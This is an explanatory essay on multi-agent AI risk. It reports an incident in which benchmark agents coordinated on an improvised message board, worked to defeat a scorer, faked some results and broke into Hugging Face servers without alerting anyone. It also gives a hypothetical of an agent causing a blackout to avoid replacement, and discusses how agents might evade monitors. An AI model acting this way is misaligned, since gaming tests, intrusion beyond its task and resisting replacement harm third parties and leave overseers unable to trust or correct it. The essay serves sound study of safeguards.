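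The two arguments are partly about different systems. Drexler's measures suit systems whose training and messages people still control, while Yudkowsky is describing systems that have become too capable for such control. Experiments with current models give each side a little support. In Anthropic's trials, copies of Claude with conflicting orders sometimes made peace in ways that went against their users' interests, but copies that could all have gained by cooperating also betrayed one another.

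### How OpenAI's agents found one another

The July 2026 incident began with a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well AI models can break into software. It gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a secret piece of data called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI ran the test with tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone.

The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They based their account of what the agents believed and wanted on the agents' messages and the reasoning that the models wrote out as they worked.

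Many of the tasks were impossible, because the flaw an agent had to use could not lead to the flag. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

Agents that were stuck looked for other ways to pass. All of them could download software through one shared service, and some noticed traces of other agents there. Late on 8 July, one agent left a message there asking for ideas. Others found it and replied, and 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages within three hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

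Most groups of agents don't work this way. *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* (Newport, 2026) describes the usual "agent swarm" as a way of managing prompts, in which one program splits up a job and hands out the parts. Newport later added a note that this description could give the wrong impression of the attack. OpenAI had separately launched each agent in the attack, and nobody had asked any of them to organise the rest.

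The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. That would have been enough to pass, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag. But the agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated, so they spent most of the next few days trying to get past this nonexistent check.

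### The coordinator and the attack

About ten hours after the first message, an agent with the same task as the founder joined the board. The newcomer had a much larger computing budget, so the founder sent it a file of notes and left much of the work to it. It became a coordinator, complaining of duplicated effort and giving other agents hundreds of assignments, mainly to replace the impossible programs with easier ones, alter the records of the agents' work, and interfere with the scoring. While it was active, it issued about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues traced the work of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received tasks from it, directly or through others.

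Agents attacked Hugging Face because they hoped private files there would contain details of how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found working login details that someone had left exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's systems reveal private data. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period joined in, and hundreds dropped other projects to do so. New leaders emerged, and agents took on separate "lanes" of the work. They eventually ran commands on 41 of the company's servers and copied four private collections of code.

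Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the leaders of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the group ended their runs, but don't know what. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI didn't connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July.

### Sacrifice and refusal

Some of the group's experiments could ruin an agent's chance of passing its own test. In one, an agent had to permanently shut down the program it was supposed to break into, to find out whether the system would load an easier one. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and urged them to volunteer. One such agent agreed, then tried to put the experiment off for two hours. Another agent told it that the result would "save hundreds", and it appears to have gone ahead, though it noted that its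 "gut says don't throw away" the rest of its budget.

The agents that made these sacrifices usually gave up less than it seems. Many volunteers had already seen their flag and believed that the scorer would fail them whatever they did. One agent gave up a very large remaining budget, but reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". Another invented a way to report on the scorer after an agent had finished, then removed its own version minutes before submitting its work because of the risk to its score. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who wrote a plain-language history of the incident, argues that some agents did believe they were giving something up. He also finds it troubling that agents with nothing to lose chose to help the group rather than warn people.

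Very few agents held back. Wijk and colleagues describe one that recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. Another kept using stolen access but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board for permission to email the owner of some private data, but dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as manipulation of a real person. Many others noted that the attack was unethical or outside their task but carried on.

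None of the agents alerted a human. The investigators searched for cases in which an agent considered doing so and found between three and six. If 1,200 agents had each had an independent 1% chance of raising the alarm, the chance of them all staying silent would have been about one in 170,000. So either the chance was far below 1% for nearly all of them or their choices were closely linked, as one would expect of copies. Some agents also saw no easy way to contact anyone, which may have contributed.

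### How far the evidence goes

The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. They had AI agents read most of this material, using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that it may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated, and they can't rule out that it lied to them. The numbers of messages and agents are therefore more reliable than the accounts of why the agents acted.

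The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence by faking results in about 7% of the transcripts, though the fakes that the investigators found were small and obvious tests. The board was less of a problem because the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on it.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on the questions and the dates, and OpenAI removed some details to protect its intellectual property. The investigators couldn't run the main model themselves or examine how training had shaped it. OpenAI's own report is the only detailed source on the effects of that training.

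According to that report, the main model had started passing notes during training. In May, an agent couldn't reach a file it needed, so it left a request on the same shared service, and other agents began doing the same. OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and believes the habit of cooperating spread from approved channels to improvised ones. Training rewarded results obtained this way. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply.

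### Did the group act as one?

The group met List and Pettit's first condition fairly well. Its message board held information that no single agent had gathered, and agents corrected some of it. For example, when their computing environments occasionally restarted without warning, the agents first blamed a shortage of memory. They dropped this explanation when others reported restarts when plenty of memory was free, and later built an automatic system to record each restart. They never corrected the mistaken belief about the scorer that the founder passed on to the coordinator.

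They also acted to achieve a goal, and some of their rules worked even when a member was missing. A shared file disappeared while the agent responsible for it was not responding. A teammate followed precedent by announcing a countdown, waiting for objections and uploading a copy. When the responsible agent returned, it thanked the teammate and left the file alone.

At other times the group was much less coherent. Agents ignored requests to wait and overwrote one another's work, and one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan. No agent could settle a dispute for the whole board. The main coordinator had a secondary role in the attack on Hugging Face and seems to have lost interest after finding nothing there that would help replace the programs.

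It is also unclear whether the goal belonged to the group or only to each of its members, as when people share a taxi because each wants to get home. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, but did not check the results carefully. Of these agents, 97 cited information about the scorer, which could have helped each one pass its own test. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group.

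Some agents called themselves a "collective" or a "swarm". *When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggests that this identity could lead models to accept tasks from others, imitate them and put the group first. The agents did all three, but ordinary copying or their training in cooperation could have produced the same behaviour. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes how one agent's cheat spread in 27 minutes among 100 Google DeepMind agents working on mathematics, partly because they were competing.

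The evidence shows AI agents acting together on a scale nobody had seen before, and their longer projects had the beginnings of group agency. The group could remember, divide up work and replace an absent member. It didn't clearly have a goal that its members lacked, and most of its activity ended when its members' runs ended.

### An easy case for cooperation

All three of Drexler's safeguards were missing, so the agents could act together with hardly any negotiation. About 95% of them were copies of one model, and most of the rest were probably GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same company. They could exchange as many messages as they liked. They had no reason to compete, because a cheat that worked for one agent would work for the others without lowering anyone's score.

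The incident is therefore weak evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that systems with different goals would unite against people. It is even weaker evidence about a pricing program, a credit model and a logistics planner, which have no common language for making a plan and gain nothing from one another's success. The agents that found the board were also a small minority of those OpenAI launched, and most were already looking for a way to cheat, so the 90% that joined the attack don't represent agents in general.

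It does count against relying on limited communication alone. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but they found a way round this within about a day. Earlier, OpenAI had wiped the first message board when it replaced the shared service on 6 July after a break-in, and agents had built another by 8 July. Anderson also cites a report by the UK AI Security Institute that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate tests.

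Drexler's idea of giving systems opposing roles has some support. After the attack, OpenAI ran its automatic reviewer, a model that checks another model's actions before they happen, on some of the agents' records. In early tests it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. But the reviewer had no contact with the group, so the test doesn't show what it would have done if the agents had been able to send it messages, or had known it was there and tried to persuade it.

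### Whether rogue groups become more ambitious

Anderson argues that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. An agent with a modest goal can usually manage alone, while one with an ambitious goal needs more computing power, access and help, so it has more reason to recruit others. Anderson draws loosely on a post by Hu and Mallen about the risk of agent swarms leading to an AI takeover.

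Suppose only 10 agents in 1,000 have ambitious goals. If half of them seek allies, but only 1% of the other 990 do, about 15 agents will seek allies, and a third of those will be ambitious. A group formed from these 15 will be far more ambitious than the population as a whole.

Goals could also change after a group has formed. If members occasionally pick up new aims, the aims that call for more influence may spread furthest, because agents that hold them try harder to persuade others. Anderson considers this step more speculative. Shutdowns tend to spare the most persistent groups, and Anderson points out that records of what rogue groups did could also enter the training data of later models.

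The July incident fits only part of this argument. The agents looked for help because they were stuck, but on faulty test questions rather than ambitious plans. Over four days and tens of thousands of messages, the group pursued only the narrow aim of passing a test. Activity on Hugging Face fell when it turned out to hold little that would help with the scorer, although the loss of so many agents at once also contributed. Anderson accepts that the evidence is mixed and expects the effect to grow as agents become more capable.

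The agents' final aim did not change, but within three days their methods escalated from asking for advice to breaking into another company. Of the 100 agents whose motives were sampled, 66 gave a general interest in gaining access or shared infrastructure as a reason for joining, as the instrumental convergence thesis would predict. A group may therefore become dangerous while pursuing a modest goal, if the goal is hard to reach and the group is persistent enough.

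The return of the message board is weaker evidence of selection than it may seem. The second group didn't have to survive the loss of the first board, because its members were copies of a model that had learned to pass notes in training. On 19 July, a later group running a different OpenAI model did build on what earlier agents had left. It found stored keys and code, used them to regain control of the shared service, and then took over part of the company's research systems. That part included the systems running the evaluations, according to OpenAI's record as quoted by Dwarkesh. Taking over those systems would fit the old aim of passing a test, but no independent investigator has examined what this group was trying to do.

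## How the threat models differ in warning signs and safeguards

The attack on Hugging Face fits more than one threat model. Someone who thinks the main danger is a model with the wrong aims would start by retraining the model, because it began passing notes in training. Someone more worried about interaction would close the channels between agents and test the agents in groups. OpenAI could do both, but a regulator or power company with a limited budget has to decide which warning signs to look for first.

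| | One general system | Bounded services, misused or badly directed | Harmful interaction | Slow loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | A system pursues an aim its makers did not want | People give obedient systems harmful orders or poor targets | Systems that may each work as intended affect one another badly | Institutions stop needing people's work and judgement |
| **Conditions needed** | Abilities far beyond its overseers', and the means to use them | Capable services, and few limits on who directs them | Systems that react to one another or share flaws, with little slack | AI that can do most jobs, and strong pressure to use it |
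| **Speed** | Perhaps years of preparation, then days or hours | Minutes to years, depending on the order | Seconds in trading, months in pricing | Decades |
| **Warning signs** | Deception in tests, unauthorised access, rapid gains in AI research | Reports of misuse, or targets met while results get worse | Sudden swings, matching actions, the same error in several systems | Workers' share of income falls, and staff stop overruling AI |
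| **Who is responsible** | Mainly the developer | Mainly the owner or user | Several owners, and whoever runs the market or network they share | Governments, companies and voters together |
| **What aligning each system achieves** | Removes most of the danger | Little, unless the system also refuses harmful orders | Prevents cheating, but not clashes between owners' interests | Keeps control possible, but people may still give it up |
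| **Main remedy** | Test its aims and abilities, and limit its access | Limit who can give which orders, and hold them liable | Test systems together, and limit how they affect one another | Keep people able and entitled to decide |

The threat models differ most in how much it would help to align every system with its owner's wishes. This would remove most of the danger from a single general system, but it could make a bounded service more dangerous, because a service that follows orders more reliably will also follow harmful ones more reliably.

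The speed at which harm develops also affects which safeguards work. An automatic pause can stop a market crash that unfolds in seconds, but not a change that takes twenty years.

### One blackout, four explanations

Suppose four firms supply a region with electricity, and each relies on its own AI system. One firm runs the power stations, another runs large batteries, a third controls chargers for electric cars, and the fourth runs the power lines. On a cold evening a line fails, leaving supply 300 megawatts short of demand, and two minutes later the whole region loses power.

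The cause might be a single general-purpose agent that the network firm has put in charge of its lines. The agent has learned that the firm plans to replace it. Over several months it has broken into the other firms' computers, and it now uses the failed line as cover for a blackout that only it can end. Engineers might have caught this by running the agent in a copy of the control room, telling it about a planned replacement and leaving a password for it to find. If the agent recognised the test, it could behave well until the end, so the firm should also have checked for unexplained logins on the real network.

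A bounded service could cause the same blackout by following a bad order. Suppose the battery firm's owner tells its trading system to sell all the stored power each evening at the highest price. The system empties the batteries at six o'clock, and the line fails at seven. The system would pass a test of whether it follows orders. To find the problem, the firm would need to test the owner's order on a simulated cold evening and measure how much power was left at seven. To guard against a criminal with a stolen password, it should also check whether one person could empty every battery without a second person's approval.

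Harmful interaction needs neither a bad aim nor a bad order. The systems that run the power stations, batteries and chargers each detect the 300-megawatt shortage and correct all of it. Together they make three times the necessary correction, which turns the shortage into a surplus of 600 megawatts. Each then corrects the whole surplus, leaving a shortage of 1,200 megawatts, and safety equipment starts disconnecting power stations to protect them. If $n$ systems each correct a fraction $c$ of an imbalance $e$, the next imbalance is

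$$e_{\text{next}} = (1 - nc)\,e$$

A single system that corrects the whole imbalance leaves none behind, so each firm's test of its own system would have found no problem. With three such systems, the imbalance doubles and changes direction at every step. It shrinks away only if $nc$, the number of systems times the fraction each corrects, is between 0 and 2. If each of the three corrects a third of the imbalance, it disappears in one step. A simulation with all three systems running would have revealed the problem within seconds. Real grids are far more complicated than this formula, but the same kind of test applies.

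If the region has slowly lost control, the original fault could be any of these, but what happens afterwards is different. Over twenty years the firms have replaced their control-room staff, and nobody left knows how to restart the grid by hand. The AI systems restore power to data centres before homes because data centres pay more, and the government, which depends on taxes from the data centres, doesn't object. An annual drill in which staff restarted part of the grid without AI would have given years of warning, as the time they needed rose from hours to days. To notice the shift in political power, someone would also have had to record who decides which customers get their electricity back first.

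These tests have so little in common that passing one is almost no evidence about the other causes.

### Four layers of protection

Tomašev and colleagues think general capability could first appear in a network of agents. They propose four layers of safeguards and don't expect any single measure to be enough. Several layers protect a network well only if they tend to fail for different reasons.

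The first layer is the design of the market in which agents trade services. Tomašev and colleagues would separate this market from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure, and monitor every connection between them. But agents are useful only if they can affect the outside world. The AI systems that run a power grid, for example, could hardly do their job from inside a sealed market. Every connection that lets agents act outside the market is also a way for harm to get out.

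Circuit breakers would slow or stop agents at signs of trouble, such as a sudden rise in transactions or one group taking most of the computing power. The response could begin with higher charges or a speed limit for a few agents and go as far as a pause in all non-essential activity. People would investigate before letting the agents resume. A five-second trading halt helped to end the Flash Crash, but a halt would be harder to use on a power grid, where supply has to match demand all the time. The grid's systems would need to switch to a simple fallback rule during the pause, such as each correcting a third of any imbalance.

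The market would also give each agent, and any agents it creates, an identity that nobody can forge, linked to its legal owner. Before taking on important work, an agent would deposit a bond. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or carelessly, the bond would go to the injured party or an insurance pool.

Charging firms for the harm they do to others would make harmful behaviour less profitable. Suppose the battery firm earns £50 each time it switches suddenly from charging to selling, but each switch costs the other firms £80 in wear and backup power. An £80 charge would turn the £50 profit into a £30 loss, so the firm would stop. Economists call such a charge a Pigouvian tax. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a database that many agents share. Repetitive entries make searching slower and less accurate for the other agents, so an agent would pay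 a high fee to add an entry that was 95% redundant and a low fee to add something new.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest a tiny tax on every interaction, which could prevent floods of requests like the 2.4 million in Anthropic's experiment. At a tenth of a penny per request, the agents would have paid £2,400, or about £20 for each of the 117 jobs accepted. The tax would also fall on useful messages, and the researchers accept that it has drawbacks.

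The second layer sets minimum standards for each agent. Before entering the market, an agent would need a certificate showing that it can resist common attacks, and it would have to renew the certificate as tests improved. It would also need a reliable off switch that stops both its own work and any work it has handed to other agents. Otherwise those agents could carry on after the owner switched it off.

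Monitoring is the third layer. Software would watch for signs such as a sudden jump in what a group of agents can do, and trained people would have the authority to intervene. Agents might learn the alarm thresholds and stay just below them, so Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping the thresholds secret and changing them. Investigators would also have tools for tracing a failure back through thousands of messages.

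The last layer is regulation. Company law already lets a court hold a whole firm liable without finding the employee at fault, and Tomašev and colleagues think something similar could work for groups of agents. In the blackout caused by interaction, a court might make the three firms share the cost, or blame the network firm for connecting them without a joint test. Insurers could charge more for risky agents and refuse to cover untested ones. Governments could also limit how much computing power any one group controls, and agree on common standards so that dangerous agents can't operate from countries with weaker rules.

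### Would a network be easier to govern?

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that many agents may be "a more governable substrate" than a single general intelligence. Regulators could record the messages and payments between agents, whereas they can't easily see what happens inside a large model. They could also slow those exchanges or cut off part of the network, which they couldn't do to a single system's reasoning.

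Monitoring messages between agents works only if the agents use channels that people can monitor. The agents that attacked Hugging Face made their own, and OpenAI didn't connect them with the attack until days after it had ended. Agents may also move from ordinary language to compressed codes because the codes are faster, even if no agent is trying to hide anything. If four firms run a power grid, a regulator can see the whole exchange between their agents only if all four share their records.

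Tomašev and colleagues also warn that safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careless agents may win customers. They propose a safety certificate that lets careful agents charge more, but admit that it isn't always possible to estimate an agent's risks in advance. Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), in *Norms at a Price*, argue that companies under competitive pressure will cut voluntary safety costs first, so governments need to address the problem.

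The other problem is that people can't check every important action. If 1,000 agents each take one such action a minute, they take 60,000 an hour. A person who needs two minutes to check each action can check 30 an hour, so checking them all would take 2,000 people. Twenty people could check a random 1%, but on average they would miss 99 of every 100 harmful actions.

AI reviewers could check far more, but Baum and colleagues point out that a capable agent may learn how an AI reviewer behaves and find its weak spots. They would instead put fixed limits where systems meet, at "interfaces, protocols, resource boundaries", and use ordinary software that people can verify. On the grid, equipment at each connection could limit how fast a firm's output changes, even if the firm's AI system had bad aims. But many harms are hard to prevent with fixed limits. Software can enforce a maximum number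 of megawatts, for example, but not a general rule against misleading customers.

### What official bodies ask for

The power to use these safeguards often belongs to different people. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents into three settings according to who can set the rules. The report, written for the Australian government department that includes the country's AI Safety Institute, makes no policy recommendations but identifies which problems no existing organisation can solve.

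A company that runs every agent in a system can change any of them. When several companies' agents interact under an agreement, as on a power grid, each company controls only its own agents and must rely on the agreement to cover the others. On the open internet, nobody is in charge. A company can move from one of these settings to another without noticing, for instance when it builds an agent to serve human customers and some of the customers turn out to be agents too.

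Reid and colleagues give the example of AI systems that manage a grid and share a power line. Each may have good reason to use more of the line, but together they can exceed its capacity. A firm that holds back will lose out to the others, so Reid and colleagues suggest shared quotas or prices. They cite simulations in which language models had to share fish, pasture or clean air. With neutral instructions, the models usually exhausted the resource quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available.

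Reid and colleagues also list compulsory delays, joint tests before and after release, and common definitions. Definitions matter even when agents exchange structured electronic forms. For example, a coffee order gives the quantity as 18 and the date as 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent prepares 18 crates for 3 July.

The report finds the largest gaps on the open internet. No widely trusted body issues identities to agents in the way that Let's Encrypt, a free service, issues security certificates to websites. Researchers who studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, found about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of nearly 90 each. If one person can create 90 agents that appear independent, those agents can all recommend one another. No operator can stop a failure that is spreading across several platforms,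 and it's unclear whether the law would protect an operator who tried.

The advice that comes with Singapore's 2026 research agenda is for developers to set rules for how agents delegate work and to study how errors could spread, and for companies that use agents to test them together even if each has passed its own tests. The agenda gives more weight than the previous year's edition to preparing society for failures, because efforts to prevent harm have left gaps. China's safety framework for AI calls for circuit breakers and "one-click control" of highly autonomous systems.

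There is broad agreement that agents should be tested together and that it should be possible to stop them, but nearly all of this is non-binding advice. Europe's binding rules mostly cover one model or system at a time.

### Rules and tests for one model at a time

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. Tech Jack Solutions reports that Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above this threshold by May 2026.

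The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can inspect models before release, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The unit that evaluates the models had 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). By October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resources of its enforcement (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026).

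A training threshold makes some sense if the danger is one very capable system, because more computation has generally produced more capable models. It is much less useful against harmful interaction, because ten thousand copies of a model count the same as one. Three of the grid's systems are enough to cause the blackout, but if each took $10^{20}$ calculations to train, 100,000 of them together would be needed to reach the threshold.

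The AI Act also regulates "high-risk" uses of AI, including in critical infrastructure, which could cover a power grid. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has postponed these rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Even then, the duties will fall on the companies that build or use each system.

Supervision could be divided too. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Office has sole responsibility for a system built on a general-purpose model if the same provider, or related ones, developed both. A power company that built its system on an unrelated provider's model would not fall under that rule, so the firms involved in one blackout could answer to different authorities.

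Developers' own tests have a similar gap. Anderson looked at system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a model. As of August 2026, he found only some basic tests of group abilities for Anthropic's Opus 5, along with the simulated business contest in which Claude formed cartels. He also cites Makins and colleagues, who showed that monitors that follow one agent at a time fail when an attacker splits a harmful job among several agents.

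### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

The best-tested safeguards come from older industries. Trading halts have worked in real markets, though they worked much better when one exchange handled all the trades. Banks have long required two people to approve a payment, and the same division of duties can keep one AI system from completing a dangerous task alone.

Evidence for newer measures comes mostly from experiments. Using a different model for one of two roles made it less common for both agents to fail. In one simulated market, a plain instruction not to collude brought prices below the competitive level. OpenAI's automatic reviewer did well on records of the Hugging Face attack, but the agents had no chance to mislead it.

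Most of the proposed market design has not been implemented. Tomašev and colleagues say many of their measures need further development. Reid and colleagues know of no reputation system in use that both resists fake identities and gives agents a reason to report bad experiences.

Some safeguards are useful against several dangers, which makes them good investments for a power company that doesn't know which threat model is right. Limiting what each system can access would restrain a general system with bad aims, a thief with a stolen password and a faulty program. Records of who gave which commands would help investigators tell these apart. Drills in which staff work without AI would prepare them for sudden failures and reveal a slow loss of skill.

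Circuit breakers have a narrower use because they can limit fast failures but would do nothing about gradual disempowerment. A company replacing its last control-room engineer, for example, would not trigger one. Reid and colleagues mention this kind of loss only briefly, noting that markets do little to prevent it because many of the losses aren't financial.

### Where safeguards conflict

If all the firms on a grid use one model, a single flaw can disable all their systems at once. Using different models reduces this danger but creates more work for the people who oversee them. Whenever a developer updates one of ten models, for example, engineers have to retest it with the other nine. A grid might get much of the benefit from two or three models, though nobody seems to have tested this.

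Communication between agents has mixed effects too. Agents that share their plans are less likely to repeat each other's corrections, but they can use the same channel to fix prices. Sharing more information also makes it easier for an agent to reveal something private, even when its instructions forbid it.

Anderson describes a similar problem in training. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator helped teach them to defer to one another, which made the Hugging Face attack easier to organise. Training agents to compete or to resist manipulation could prevent this, but it might also make them more aggressive, or so committed to their current goal that people would find them harder to correct.

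Perhaps the most serious conflict is over who can stop the whole network. A central body with access to every system is valuable in a fast failure, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the AI network itself, could take over that body and use its controls as a weapon. A general system trying to escape its makers would have good reason to attack that body first. Dividing the power to shut down the network among several organisations would make a takeover harder, but they might not agree in time during a failure like the two-minute blackout. One compromise is to let any of them trigger a short pause alone, but require several to agree before anyone can extend the pause or change the systems.
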